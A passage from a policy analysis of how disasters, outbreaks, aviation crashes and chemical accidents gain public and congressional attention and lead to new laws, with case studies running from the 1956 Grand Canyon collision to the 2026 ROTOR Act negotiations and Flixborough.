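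Birkland also compared what witnesses talked about. Those who mentioned a particular earthquake mostly discussed disaster relief, while those who spoke about earthquakes in general mostly discussed the national program for reducing earthquake damage. Hurricane witnesses talked about relief in both cases. So a disaster can draw many witnesses to hearings without turning Congress's attention to prevention, and you can't see the difference by only counting witnesses.

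The two technological cases differed more. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups testified more often than before and were more likely to name specific spills. Oil companies testified less often and, when they did, talked about spills in general. The nuclear industry was much more willing to discuss its own accident at Three Mile Island, where the damage was invisible and its meaning was open to argument. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, concludes that outrage at the visible damage in Alaska ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil spill law, whereas Three Mile Island had less concrete results in a field that was already polarized.

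Neither accident killed anyone at the time, so deaths cannot explain that contrast, but pictures may explain some of it. Viewers saw oiled birds and sea mammals in what they thought of as untouched wilderness. Birkland wonders whether the spill would have had the same influence twenty years earlier, when broadcasters could not have sent live images from Alaska. His explanation of why some events had more effect is partly interpretation, because his models measured only the size of the debate and he did not study the content of the stories people told about each event.

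### Disease outbreaks, 1995 to 2020

DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, applied a similar approach to infectious disease. They counted how often the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* mentioned Covid-19, SARS, Ebola, avian flu and swine flu in each of the 103 quarters from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. For the newspaper, they searched headlines and opening paragraphs. They then estimated how the two counts changed as the number of cases worldwide rose.

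The outbreaks differed greatly in size, so DeLeo and colleagues measured each in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical amount by which a disease's quarterly case count varied. They report that one standard deviation more Covid-19 cases brought almost 70 percent more entries in the *Congressional Record* and over 300 percent more stories in the *Times*. However, their statistical model uses a logarithmic scale, so the increases it implies, shown in the table, are larger than the published percentages.

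| Outbreak | One standard deviation in quarterly cases | Change in *Congressional Record* entries | Change in *New York Times* stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 | about 1,729,000 | roughly double | roughly 30 times as many |
| SARS | about 685 | up 17 percent (weak evidence) | up 37 percent |
| Ebola, 2014 epidemic | about 1,526 | no clear effect | up 48 percent |
| Avian flu | about 8 | up 37 percent | no clear effect |

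The thirtyfold figure is only a rough estimate. Covid-19 existed in only three of the 103 quarters, and DeLeo and colleagues warn that nine months of data are a thin basis for it. The pandemic undoubtedly drew far more attention than any earlier outbreak.

Avian flu never infected more than 120 people a year, yet a few extra cases coincided with a rise of more than a third in congressional mentions. Swine flu made hundreds of thousands of people sick in 2009 but had no clear effect on either count. The likely reason is that in 2005 and 2006 people feared avian flu would begin to spread from person to person, which would have turned a rare infection caught from birds into a pandemic.

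DeLeo and colleagues argued that Covid-19 was not a classic focusing event, partly because of its global reach and partly because officials knew of it before the public did. The dates support the second point. China reported a cluster of respiratory infections on December 31, 2019. The US Food and Drug Administration issued emergency protocols for testing on January 4, two days before the *Times* first covered the outbreak, and widespread coverage began only in February and March.

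Once Covid-19 reached the agenda, it left little room for anything else. Between March and June 2020, members of Congress worked mostly from home and returned for three series of votes, all on Covid-19. They put off other legislation until late in the year. Even a serious unrelated disaster would have had trouble getting their attention that spring.

### Competition for the news

The best evidence on how events compete for attention comes from *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007), a study of American aid to victims of natural disasters abroad. It opens with two storms in India. One reportedly killed 278 people in May 1999, on the same day that a student wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting extensively and ignored the storm, whose victims got no US government relief. A storm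 of similar size had struck India about a year earlier, when there was less other news. The networks covered it, the US ambassador declared it a disaster two days later, and relief followed.

Two storms are too few to prove much, so Eisensee and Strömberg examined 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The networks covered roughly one in ten, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance helped in 19 percent. A severe disaster tends to attract both coverage and aid, so the two would go together even if coverage had no effect on officials. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore needed something that would change the coverage without changing the need for help.

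"News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief" uses the Olympic Games and a measure called "news pressure" to test whether news coverage affects relief. News pressure is the number of minutes that an evening broadcast gives to its top three segments. On the day in 1995 when a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, those segments averaged sixteen and a half minutes of a half-hour program. Other American news does not change how severe a foreign disaster is, so if relief falls when the news is full, reduced coverage is the likeliest reason.

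When the top three news segments ran 2.4 minutes longer, on average, over the 40 days after a disaster, the chance of coverage dropped by 4 percentage points and the chance of relief by 3. During the Olympics, the chance of coverage dropped by about 5 points and the chance of relief by about 6. To have the same chance of relief, a disaster during the Olympics needed three times as many deaths as one at an ordinary time, and a disaster in the busiest news period needed about six times as many as one in the quietest.

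News coverage had little effect on relief for the very mildest disasters, or for the very worst, which would have received it anyway. Averaged over all disasters, coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points. For borderline disasters, those that reached the news only when little else was happening, the estimated increase was close to 70 points, with a wide margin of error.

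These results apply to law only by analogy. One ambassador could declare a foreign disaster, which initially released no more than $25,000, whereas a statute needs a majority in each chamber of a legislature. Eisensee and Strömberg also left out technological accidents. They expect the same mechanisms to work in domestic policy, though perhaps less strongly because voters have other sources of information about events at home.

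Research on the biggest news stories also finds that luck matters. The political scientist Amber Boydstun and her colleagues study "media storms", sudden surges of coverage so heavy that even people who ignore the news hear about the event. They compared pairs of similar events, only one of which set off a storm. According to UC Davis' summary of their findings, *What Is a Media Storm?*, a storm needs a dramatic event, a political climate in which the event fits existing debates, and free space on the news agenda. Advocates can work on the political climate in advance, but they cannot control what else happens that week.

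### Whether the public has become numb

*Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) argues that focusing events have lost some of their power. It uses Google searches over a one-year period to compare public interest in eighteen hurricanes, six from before the Covid-19 pandemic, six from during it and six from after. Interest was significantly lower during the pandemic and had not recovered afterward. The paper suggests that the volume of information and misinformation, together with political polarization, has made it harder for any event to stand out and for advocates to explain what it means.

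Competition for attention could explain the dip during the pandemic, when one subject filled the news. It explains the results for the later hurricanes less easily. But six storms are a small sample, and a few that were weak or missed large cities could lower the average. Google Trends also reports a term's share of all searches, so interest in hurricanes can seem to fall when people search more for other things. Even a real fall in searches would not show that polarization caused it.

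Eisensee and Strömberg had looked for a simpler kind of fatigue and found the opposite. Networks were about 7 percent more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. A recent disaster seems to have made the next one more newsworthy, at least over a few days in the age of network television. Years of overlapping crises may have a different effect, but evidence from one set of hurricanes isn't enough to establish that.

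The numbing argument also concerns the public, but legislators make the laws, and a committee can hold hearings on a hurricane that few people searched for online. If public interest has become harder to arouse, specialists and lobbyists may have more say in what happens after a disaster.

### Why deaths are a poor guide to alarm

Disasters that kill more people tend to draw more news coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries, and found that foreign coverage of a disaster is strongly related to its death toll. Eisensee and Strömberg found that a tenfold increase in deaths raised the chance of coverage by about 10 percentage points.

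The type of disaster can affect coverage more than very large differences in deaths. Fetzer and Garg found that coverage is heavily skewed toward earthquakes, accidents and wildfires, and away from floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. In the American television data, a food shortage had to kill almost 39,000 people for every one killed by a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. A disaster in Africa needed 45 times as many deaths as a similar one in Europe. Official labels also affect attention. A category 5 hurricane receives on average 4.6 times as much attention online as a category 1 hurricane with the same damage and number of deaths.

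The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people treat an accident as a signal, an explanation that applies especially well to technology. In slides for Decision Research, the institute he helped found, he defines an accident's *signal value* as the perception that it provides new information about how likely similar or worse accidents are. In his account, signal value determines how serious the accident seems, how much coverage it gets and what it eventually costs the company or industry responsible. Those costs can include lost sales, lawsuits and new regulation.

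Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on characteristics such as how new, how controllable and how deadly they seemed. The answers clustered around two qualities, dread and unfamiliarity. People feel the most dread about hazards that seem uncontrollable and could kill many at once. Hazards are most unfamiliar when they are new and their effects are invisible or delayed. An accident most strongly signals further danger when the technology scores high on both qualities. A train wreck can kill dozens of people and cause little wider alarm, because people believe they understand trains and don't conclude that trains are more dangerous than they had thought, whereas a minor accident at a nuclear reactor may lead people to reconsider the safety of every reactor.

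Slovic's examples of accidents with high signal value are the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984 and, in 1986, the Chernobyl reactor explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Bhopal killed thousands of people and would have drawn attention for its death toll alone. Challenger is the better example because it killed seven people, yet the next day's news was the most concentrated of any day in 1986, by Eisensee and Strömberg's measure. The most concentrated day of 1979 came during the accident at Three Mile Island. According to a magazine passage that Slovic quotes, people in such cases were frightened by "the spectre of suddenly vanishing competence."

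Slovic's ratings are more useful than his examples because people can rate a technology before anything goes wrong, whereas it is easy to call an accident a strong signal once people have panicked about it. Signal value also helps explain the attention to avian flu, which was unfamiliar, often fatal and possibly the start of something much larger. It is less useful for predicting what people will want done, since an alarmed public may ask for a ban, an inquiry or only a different operator.

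### When a narrow escape reassures people

Experiments by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study decision-making in organizations, suggest that near misses often reassure people, even though they show that a disaster was possible. In work published in 2008, they asked business students, NASA staff and others to assess the manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped safety checks under time pressure. Some participants read that the mission went well. Others read that a fault appeared after launch but the craft survived because the sun happened to be in a helpful position. A third group read that the same fault ended the mission.

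The manager made the same decisions in all three versions, but participants judged the manager about as favorably after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and far more harshly after the failure. They treated the outcome as evidence of good judgment, although it depended on the sun's position.

In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a rover across Mars when there was some risk of a damaging storm. Those who learned that earlier drives in similar conditions had ended safely were more willing to take the risk, even though everyone had the same information about the odds. The past escapes seem to have made those odds feel less threatening.

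Later experiments by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin help explain when a near miss reassures people and when it warns them. People who read that previous hurricanes had left nearby homes undamaged became less inclined to protect themselves. The effect weakened or reversed when the description made it obvious that the escape was narrow, for example by mentioning that a tree had crushed an empty car. Nobody was hurt in either version, but the crushed car made it easy to picture somebody inside.

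These were hypothetical choices by individuals, and no experiment of this kind measures what a legislature would do. Dillon and Tinsley's participants were judging or managing an activity with an apparent record of success, whereas Slovic's account concerns a public that watches an unfamiliar technology from outside. The same event could therefore alarm outsiders and reassure the people who run the technology. For example, an engineer may see that a plant's backup system worked, while a nearby resident learns for the first time that the plant needed one. This difference can make it harder for a near miss to lead to a law, because lawmakers often rely on engineers to tell them what happened.

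### How long a window stays open

These studies measure attention, which is related to a proposal's chance of adoption but can disappear long before that chance does. None of them measures the policy window directly. That would require estimating how the chance of adoption changed month by month after a disaster, and including disasters that led to no policy change.

News coverage is usually brief. Of the foreign disasters covered on American network news, 85 percent appeared on only one day. The chance that a network would run its first story on a disaster fell quickly until about the twentieth day, then stayed low. Most of these disasters were distant and moderate in size, so a large accident at home would surely hold attention for longer. Boydstun's media storms last at least a week by definition, so that minimum can't be used to estimate when a typical storm ends.

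People may also connect an event to its wider cause after the first shock has passed. A study of 65 million tweets about eighteen hurricanes, reported by Scientific American, found that posts about climate change jumped in affected areas in the three weeks after a storm. In the United States, internet searches about climate change also rose after tropical cyclones, but with a lag of months. Advocates who want to use a disaster to promote broader reform may therefore have somewhat more time to act than the news coverage suggests.

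Legislation can take much longer. Birkland lists the California earthquake laws and programs that he links to particular earthquakes, and the dates allow a rough check of this.

| Earthquake | Laws and programs that Birkland links to it | Years until adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Long Beach, 1933 | Field Act and Riley Act | Less than 1 |
| San Fernando, 1971 | Fault zoning (1972), hospital safety (1973), a seismic safety commission (1975) | 1 to 4 |
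| Coalinga, 1983 | Rules for unreinforced masonry buildings (1986) | 3 |
| Mexico City, 1985 | Hazard reduction and safety of essential service buildings (1986) | 1 |
| Loma Prieta, 1989 | A bond for strengthening public buildings, and hazard mapping (1990) | 1 |
| Northridge, 1994 | Hospital strengthening and marine oil terminals (1994) | Less than 1 |

Most of these measures came within about three years, long after television crews had left. He also links a 1986 program for strengthening bridges to the San Fernando earthquake fifteen years earlier, but that gap seems too long to count as one window. California is a favorable case because it has frequent earthquakes and many specialists who kept working on the subject between them. The list contains only successes, so we can't tell from it how often laws failed to pass.

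Birkland chose a two-year period in which to look for effects in his own research, but writers sometimes treat it as the length of a window. He says that some effects come and go quickly and that others play out over a much longer time. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions by quarter, so a two-week burst of attention would look the same in their data as a two-month one.

The figures support only a rough range. Heavy public attention usually lasts days or weeks, and a legislature may remain willing to act for a year or more if somebody keeps raising the subject. This supports Chatham House's advice to draft proposals before a disaster, because people who start afterward will probably finish after the public has lost interest. They won't necessarily be too late, since some of California's laws took years to pass. By then, the people still paying attention were mostly those who knew the subject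 best.

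## Aviation accidents

Air crashes have led to new American laws more regularly than most other technological accidents, and the dates of the crashes and laws are easy to establish. Aviation is therefore a good sector for measuring time to law, the time between a disaster and the enactment of a law in response.

Most of the cases involve two agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces safety rules. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), created in 1967, investigates accidents, publishes their causes and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them.

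| Disaster | Deaths | Law | Time to law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Canyon collision, June 30, 1956 | 128 | Federal Aviation Act, August 23, 1958 | 784 days |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | nearly 3,000 | Aviation and Transportation Security Act, November 19, 2001 | 69 days |
| Colgan Air Flight 3407, February 12, 2009 | 50 | Airline Safety and FAA Extension Act, August 1, 2010 | 535 days |
| Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, October 29, 2018, and March 10, 2019 | 346 | Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, December 27, 2020 | 790 days from the first, 658 from the second |
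| Collision near Reagan National Airport, January 29, 2025 | 67 | ROTOR Act, agreed but not enacted | 677 days without a law by December 7, 2026 |

Like Birkland's list of earthquake laws, the table omits disasters that led to no law, but it suggests that the death toll is a poor predictor of how quickly a law passes. A law passed sooner after the crash near Buffalo, which killed 50 people, than after the Boeing crashes, which killed 346, although the Boeing crashes happened abroad.

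### The Grand Canyon collision

On June 30, 1956, two airliners that had left Los Angeles three minutes apart collided over the Grand Canyon, killing everyone on board. They were in uncontrolled airspace, where pilots had to watch for other planes themselves. According to the FAA's *Brief History*, American air traffic had more than doubled since the Second World War, but the country had done little to reduce the risk of midair collisions.

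Officials were studying the problem before the collision. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower* begins its account in January 1955, when Nelson Rockefeller, chairman of a presidential committee on government organization, complained that nobody had taken a good look at the future of air transport. In February 1956, four months before the collision, President Eisenhower asked Edward Curtis, a retired general, to plan what the country would need.

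After the collision, Curtis issued an interim report proposing a temporary Airways Modernization Board to start developing one air traffic control system for civil and military planes. The cabinet approved the idea in two days. Eisenhower signed the law, which followed Curtis's draft almost word for word, on August 14, 1957, 410 days after the collision. Curtis's final report recommended a permanent, independent aviation agency, but the administration did not plan to send Congress a bill for one until January 1959.

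Two more collisions upset that schedule. A fighter jet and an airliner collided over Las Vegas in April 1958, killing 49 people, and a military training jet and an airliner collided over Maryland on May 20, killing 12. Committee chairmen introduced bills the next day. Some legislators had wanted to give the temporary board time to work, but fewer did after the Maryland collision, according to *Federal Aviation Act (1958)*, an encyclopedia entry. Eisenhower signed the act 95 days after that collision. It gave a single new agency, the FAA, authority over airspace for civil and military aircraft and the power to write safety rules. A separate body, the Civil Aeronautics Board, continued to investigate accidents.

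*Air Law*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, may overstate the crashes' influence when it says it took several major air tragedies to awaken Congress. Curtis began work before the first of them, and the administration already intended to propose the agency. The 1958 collisions clearly brought the law forward by some months, but they seem to have changed little of its content.

### The September 11 attacks

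Of the cases here, the attacks of September 11, 2001, led to legislation fastest. Sixty-nine days after the attacks, President Bush signed a law that moved airport security from private contractors to the federal government. Because the attacks were deliberate, they provide little evidence of how lawmakers treat accidents.

Investigators had criticized airport security before the September 11 attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack* cites a June 2000 report in which Congress's auditors found that screeners did an unsatisfactory job of detecting dangerous objects. In March 2001, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that airports and airlines often ignored the rules on background checks for their staff. Members of Congress were also frustrated that regulators had been so slow to carry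 out earlier security laws.

The Senate passed its bill 100 to 0 a month after the attacks, but the House passed a different one on November 1. The hardest question was whether screeners should be federal employees. Supporters thought this would restore public confidence, while opponents feared an expensive bureaucracy that would struggle to fire poor workers. Under the compromise, the government had a year to hire screeners for all but five airports, and airports could later apply to return to contractors. According to the Southeast Missourian's *Congress OKs sweeping air security bill*, staff then worked all night to write the text.

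Lawmakers also had an economic reason to hurry. Abrams reported in *New air security begins* that they wanted to persuade people before Thanksgiving that it was safe to fly again. The chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee called the law "more than anything else an airline stimulus bill".

The law gave airports 60 days to start screening every checked bag or matching it to a passenger on the flight, and gave a new Transportation Security Administration three months to take over from the FAA. As with the Patriot Act, most of the ideas were older than the attacks, although *The World Changed Today* (Birkland, 2004) found some innovation in cockpit security. That exception makes sense because security officials had concentrated since the late 1980s on keeping explosives off planes and had done less to stop someone from taking over the controls.

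### Colgan Air Flight 3407

On February 12, 2009, a turboprop flown by the regional airline Colgan Air stalled as it approached Buffalo, New York, and crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and a man in the house. The NTSB found that the captain had reacted to the stall warning by pulling the nose up when he should have pushed it down. Its investigation also drew attention to tired pilots who commuted long distances to work, and to flight tests the captain had failed earlier in his career.

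Relatives of the victims organized and went to Washington repeatedly. In the summer of 2010, Congress passed a law that required the FAA to write new rules on fatigue, improve training for stalls and create a database of pilots' records. Much of this had been recommended before. Fatigue, for example, had been on the NTSB's list of most wanted improvements since 1990.

New limits on pilots' working hours took effect in January 2014, almost five years after the crash. The FAA did not complete its rule on the records database until 2021.

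#### The 1,500-hour rule

The law's most disputed provision raised the requirements for first officers, the second pilots on airline flights. Before the crash, they could start work with a commercial license and about 250 hours of flying. From August 2013, the law required them to hold the same certificate as captains, which normally takes 1,500 hours. Military pilots can qualify with 750 hours and graduates of approved university programs with 1,000 or 1,250.

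Critics of the 1,500-hour rule, led by regional airlines, point out that it would not have kept either pilot out of the cockpit, since the captain had flown more than 3,000 hours and the first officer more than 2,000. The NTSB had not recommended the rule, and the FAA's own economic analysis found no measurable relationship between the requirement and accidents.

Critics also cite the Pilot Source Study, a series of studies of airline training records by researchers at American universities. It found that new pilots with 500 to 1,000 hours tended to need less extra training than those with more hours. One explanation is that people build hours cheaply, by teaching beginners or towing banners in good weather, and may lose some of the skills they learned at flight school. Regional airlines add that the rule has made pilots scarce and caused small towns to lose their flights.

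The victims' families and the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest American pilots' union, reply that flying has become much safer. In the almost sixteen years between the Colgan crash and the collision near Reagan airport, accidents on scheduled flights by American airlines killed only two passengers. Defenders of the law argue that pilots learn judgment in command that they cannot learn in a simulator, and that the pilot shortage stems more from low pay. They also cite the reduced requirements as proof that the law gives credit for good training.

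The best evidence on each side is inconclusive. The safety record reflects every part of the 2010 law, better aircraft, and a decline in fatal crashes that began before the law. European airlines, which hire first officers with far fewer hours after intensive training, have also had few fatal accidents. But the Pilot Source Study measured success in training, which is only loosely related to crashes, and serious accidents are now so rare that researchers could hardly detect a modest benefit from the rule.

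The argument that Congress chose the wrong remedy is stronger than the argument that it acted in haste. Congress took almost eighteen months and had the NTSB's conclusions for the last six. A minimum number of flight hours was easy to explain and check, and it had the support of a union whose members gain when pilots are scarce. Whether the requirement counts as overreaction in Maor's sense depends on its safety benefit, which nobody has managed to measure.

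The rule has also been hard to change. In 2022, the FAA refused a regional airline's request to let graduates of its own academy start with 750 hours. An attempt to count more simulator time toward the requirement also failed, and Congress left the rule in place when it reauthorized the FAA in 2024. Few legislators want to vote against victims' families on safety, so a requirement with uncertain benefits can last for a long time.

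### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

On October 29, 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manuals.

The first crash barely opened a policy window. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots of an existing emergency procedure, and the planes kept flying while people argued over the quality of the airline's maintenance and crew. The second crash made it much harder to believe that these explained the first. Other countries grounded the plane, and the FAA followed on March 13. This case fits well with research that DeLeo and colleagues report, in which repeated experience opened windows that single events did not.

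For decades, the FAA had let manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new aircraft. Congress encouraged the agency to delegate more of this work in a law signed 24 days before the Lion Air crash. The Transportation Department's inspector general had criticized the FAA's supervision of this system years earlier, but Congress had no bill pending to tighten it.

The 2020 law depended more on new investigations than earlier laws had. In September 2019, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers reconsider their assumptions about how quickly pilots respond to several alarms at once. A House committee investigated Boeing and the FAA for eighteen months. Congress passed the law as part of a large spending package in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, gives the agency more control over which company employees may act on its behalf,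 and protects whistleblowers.

The FAA had already approved a repaired 737 MAX for service when the law passed. The grounding had dealt with the immediate danger within three days of the second crash, whereas the law, passed 655 days after the grounding, was mainly about future aircraft. Congress also relaxed one of the law's provisions under pressure. The provision barred the FAA from certifying planes without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Two new versions of the 737 were still uncertified at that deadline, and Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements.

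### The collision near Reagan airport

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. It was the deadliest air crash in the United States since 2001.

Most of the legislative argument since then has been about ADS-B. Aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcast their position, and those with ADS-B In receive the broadcasts and can show their pilots where other aircraft are. The FAA has required ADS-B Out near busy airports since 2020 but has never required ADS-B In, which the NTSB has recommended since 2008. The helicopter had its ADS-B Out turned off for security reasons, although it was on a training flight. According to ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026), investigators found that the system wasn't working anyway. The NTSB's chairwoman,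 Jennifer Homendy, has said that ADS-B In on both aircraft would have prevented the collision.

There had also been many near misses. The NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within about a mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The FAA had these data but did not change the helicopter route until after the collision, when it restricted helicopter traffic within weeks. One would expect something like this from Dillon and Tinsley's experiments on lucky escapes, because controllers and pilots had seen thousands of close passes end safely.

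Six months after the collision, senators introduced the ROTOR Act, which would require ADS-B In. Plane & Pilot's *ROTOR Act Set for Passage in Senate* reports that they tried and failed to attach it to the annual defense bill. The Senate passed it separately and unanimously on December 17, 2025. In a statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz*, the families asked the House to make it law by the first anniversary of the collision.

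The House missed that date. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) listed the White House, the Defense Department and the NTSB among the bill's supporters, but the Defense Department withdrew its support shortly before the vote (Keen, *U.S. House Rejects ROTOR Act after Pentagon Withdraws Support*). House leaders had brought up the bill under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The vote on February 24, 2026, was 264 to 133 in favor, so the bill would have passed if one opponent had switched sides.

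House leaders turned instead to their own ALERT Act, which tried to address all of the NTSB's roughly 50 recommendations. The House passed it 396 to 10 on April 15, according to the Aircraft Electronics Association's *When ROTOR Meets ALERT*. Both chambers had now voted overwhelmingly for reform, but for different bills, and negotiations lasted until the end of the year. In mid-November, lawmakers agreed on the rules for civilian planes. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reported that they had still not settled the military provisions.

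Congressional leaders announced a complete agreement on December 7, under the ROTOR Act's name. It narrows the exemption that let military aircraft fly near busy airports without broadcasting their position (Senate Commerce Committee, *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT*, 2026). Routine and training flights would no longer qualify, and the FAA would have a year to bring its own rules into line. The bill also orders safety reviews of helicopter routes nationwide. Aircraft would need ADS-B In by 2031 (Blair, *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan safety deal following deadly 2025 DCA plane crash*, 2026). Congress had not voted on the agreement as of that day, but its leaders expected to include it in a year-end package, probably a government funding bill.

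If the agreement becomes law, the policy window will have stayed open for almost two years, far longer than the crash held the public's attention. The remedy had existed for seventeen years when the aircraft collided, and hardly anyone in Congress opposed the general idea. The delay came from the cost and scope of the equipment rules and from the military's wish to keep some flights hidden. Even if the agreement is enacted, its main requirement would not become binding until about six years after the crash.

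### Which crashes draw coverage and action

In *The Plane Truth*, Cobb and Primo (2003) examined every American airline crash of the 1990s to see which received news coverage and how the government responded. They argue that regulation is disjointed and reactive because officials respond to the crashes that make news. Politicians often propose rules after a crash, but these proposals often do not lead to meaningful change.

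Cobb and Primo's opening chapter, *Plane Crashes and Public Policy*, starts with the week in July 1996 when TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing 230 people. Another 842 people died on American roads that week. None of those accidents made the national news, but the explosion became the top press story of the year. Cobb and Primo attribute such coverage to death, drama and mystery. A disaster gets more attention when nobody knows the cause, or when a prominent person or company may be to blame. Passengers have no control once the cabin door closes, so they want an explanation for a crash that implies someone can prevent the next one.

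The TWA 800 crash shows that media coverage can be a weak predictor of regulatory action. Many people first suspected a bomb, but the NTSB traced the explosion to vapor in a nearly empty fuel tank and began recommending ways to make tanks less flammable in 1996. The FAA did not issue its main rule on tank flammability until 2008.

The response was faster after ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades in May 1996, killing 110 people. The plane was carrying chemical oxygen generators, which started a fire. According to PBS's *The Deadliest Plane Crash*, the FAA banned them as cargo and tightened its rules on hazardous materials. Congress also ended the agency's dual mandate to promote and regulate airlines. The Hill's *If you're afraid of flying there's reason to relax*, a book review, describes that change as cosmetic and unlikely to have prevented the crash. The narrow cargo rule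 got less political attention but addressed the cause more directly.

Cobb and Primo want regulators to spend less effort on the latest crash and more on lasting weaknesses such as outdated air traffic control. In *Crash Course*, Matthew Wald (2004), who covered transportation safety for the *New York Times*, disputed both their evidence and their conclusion. He pointed out that they had relied largely on newspaper articles. Newspapers ignore much of what the FAA does, so a study based on them will tend to find that the agency reacts to news coverage. He added that they rarely named the greater risks the FAA was supposedly neglecting, and that the one they did mention, runway collisions, was already a priority.

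Wald's first objection seems right. Another problem is that a crash produces both news coverage and evidence of its cause, such as wreckage and recordings, so when the FAA fixes that cause, it may be responding to either. Cobb and Primo's own figures also suggest that air safety rules had not been very expensive. The median FAA regulation cost $23,000 for each year of life it saved, compared with an average of $7.6 million at the Environmental Protection Agency. The two measures are not strictly comparable, because a few very costly rules can raise an average, but the gap is very large.

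### What makes aviation unusual

The sociologist Charles Perrow, whom Cobb and Primo quote, thought the aircraft and airline industries were "uniquely favored to support safety efforts". Several of his reasons also help explain why crashes so often lead to new laws.

Independent investigation may be the most important reason aviation accidents lead to reform. Because the NTSB neither writes rules nor promotes airlines, it can blame the FAA when the evidence supports it, as it did after the collision near Reagan airport. Its final report usually comes out a year or more after a crash, which renews attention to the subject and gives lawmakers an agreed account of what went wrong. The Board also keeps a record of its rejected recommendations. After a new crash, it can show that it asked for a remedy years earlier, and those who refused have to explain why. But regulators can ignore such advice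 for a long time when there have been no recent deaths, as they did with ADS-B.

Families are easier to organize after an air crash than after thousands of separate road accidents. The airline has a list of who was on board, and since 1996 federal law has required the NTSB and the airlines to help the relatives, which often brings them together. Relatives have kept up pressure after the news coverage ended. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026) describes relatives of the Reagan airport victims appearing with Senator Ted Cruz to announce the November agreement, nearly 22 months after the crash. But they could not win the February vote against the Pentagon. The 1,500-hour rule suggests that families' influence can also help keep a weak remedy in place.

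Members of Congress fly often, and many use Reagan National to travel home. Some have died in crashes, including Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico, who was killed in an airliner crash in 1935. The Senate investigated, and its criticism of the government's aviation bureau contributed to a reorganization of aviation regulation in 1938. Members' own risk may be part of why Congress acts on aviation safety, although it is hard to separate from the other reasons to act. Members were just as exposed to a midair collision during the seventeen years when they did not require ADS-B In.

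Airlines need people to believe that flying is safe, and one company's crash can hurt its rivals. After the ValuJet crash, the share prices of low-cost airlines fell sharply, while those of the major carriers rose slightly. An airline may therefore welcome rules that reassure passengers and bind its competitors too. After September 11, the industry wanted the government to take over passenger screening, which airlines had been paying for. Regional airlines have fought the 1,500-hour rule because it raises their costs and does little to reassure passengers, few of whom know how many hours their first officer has flown.

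## Chemical accidents

Chemical accidents lack several of the features that help air crashes lead to new laws. Few lawmakers live beside a chemical plant, and the United States had no independent board to investigate chemical accidents until 1998. The time between an accident and the resulting law has ranged from two months to almost six years.

| Disaster | Harm | Law or rule | Time to law | Time to effect |
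|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flixborough, England, June 1, 1974 | 28 deaths | Health and Safety at Work Act, July 31, 1974 | 60 days | 244 days |
| Seveso, Italy, July 10, 1976 | No immediate deaths, tens of thousands of people exposed | European directive, June 24, 1982 | 2,175 days | 563 days |
| Bhopal, India, December 3, 1984 | Thousands of deaths, over 500,000 people exposed | India: Environment (Protection) Act, May 23, 1986 | 536 days | 180 days |
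| Bhopal | As above | US: Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, October 17, 1986 | 683 days | 623 days for the first emissions reports |
| Bhopal | As above | US: Clean Air Act Amendments, November 15, 1990 | 2,173 days | 3,140 days for the main prevention rule |
| West, Texas, April 17, 2013 | 15 deaths | US: regulation of January 13, 2017, but no federal statute | 1,367 days | Main prevention duties due in 2021 but repealed in 2019 |

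The number of deaths explains little of this variation. The fastest law followed an accident that killed 28 people, and it passed quickly because Parliament was already considering it.

### Flixborough

On a Saturday afternoon in 1974, an explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough in Lincolnshire. According to *Major Hazards* (Williams, 1992), a badly designed modification to the plant failed and released several tonnes of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid. The vapor formed a cloud, which caught fire and exploded. The blast damaged 1,821 houses, shops and factories. It would probably have killed many more people on a weekday, when the plant's offices were full.

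Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act became law 60 days after the explosion, but it would very likely have passed that year anyway. In 1972, a committee under Lord Robens had recommended that one national authority replace a patchwork of inspectorates. Commercial Motor's *An outline of the new law* reports that all parties wanted to act on the committee's findings. A Conservative government introduced a bill in January 1974 but lost it when Parliament dissolved the next month. The new Labour government presented a similar bill on March 21, ten weeks before the explosion, according to Hansard (1974), the official record of Parliament.

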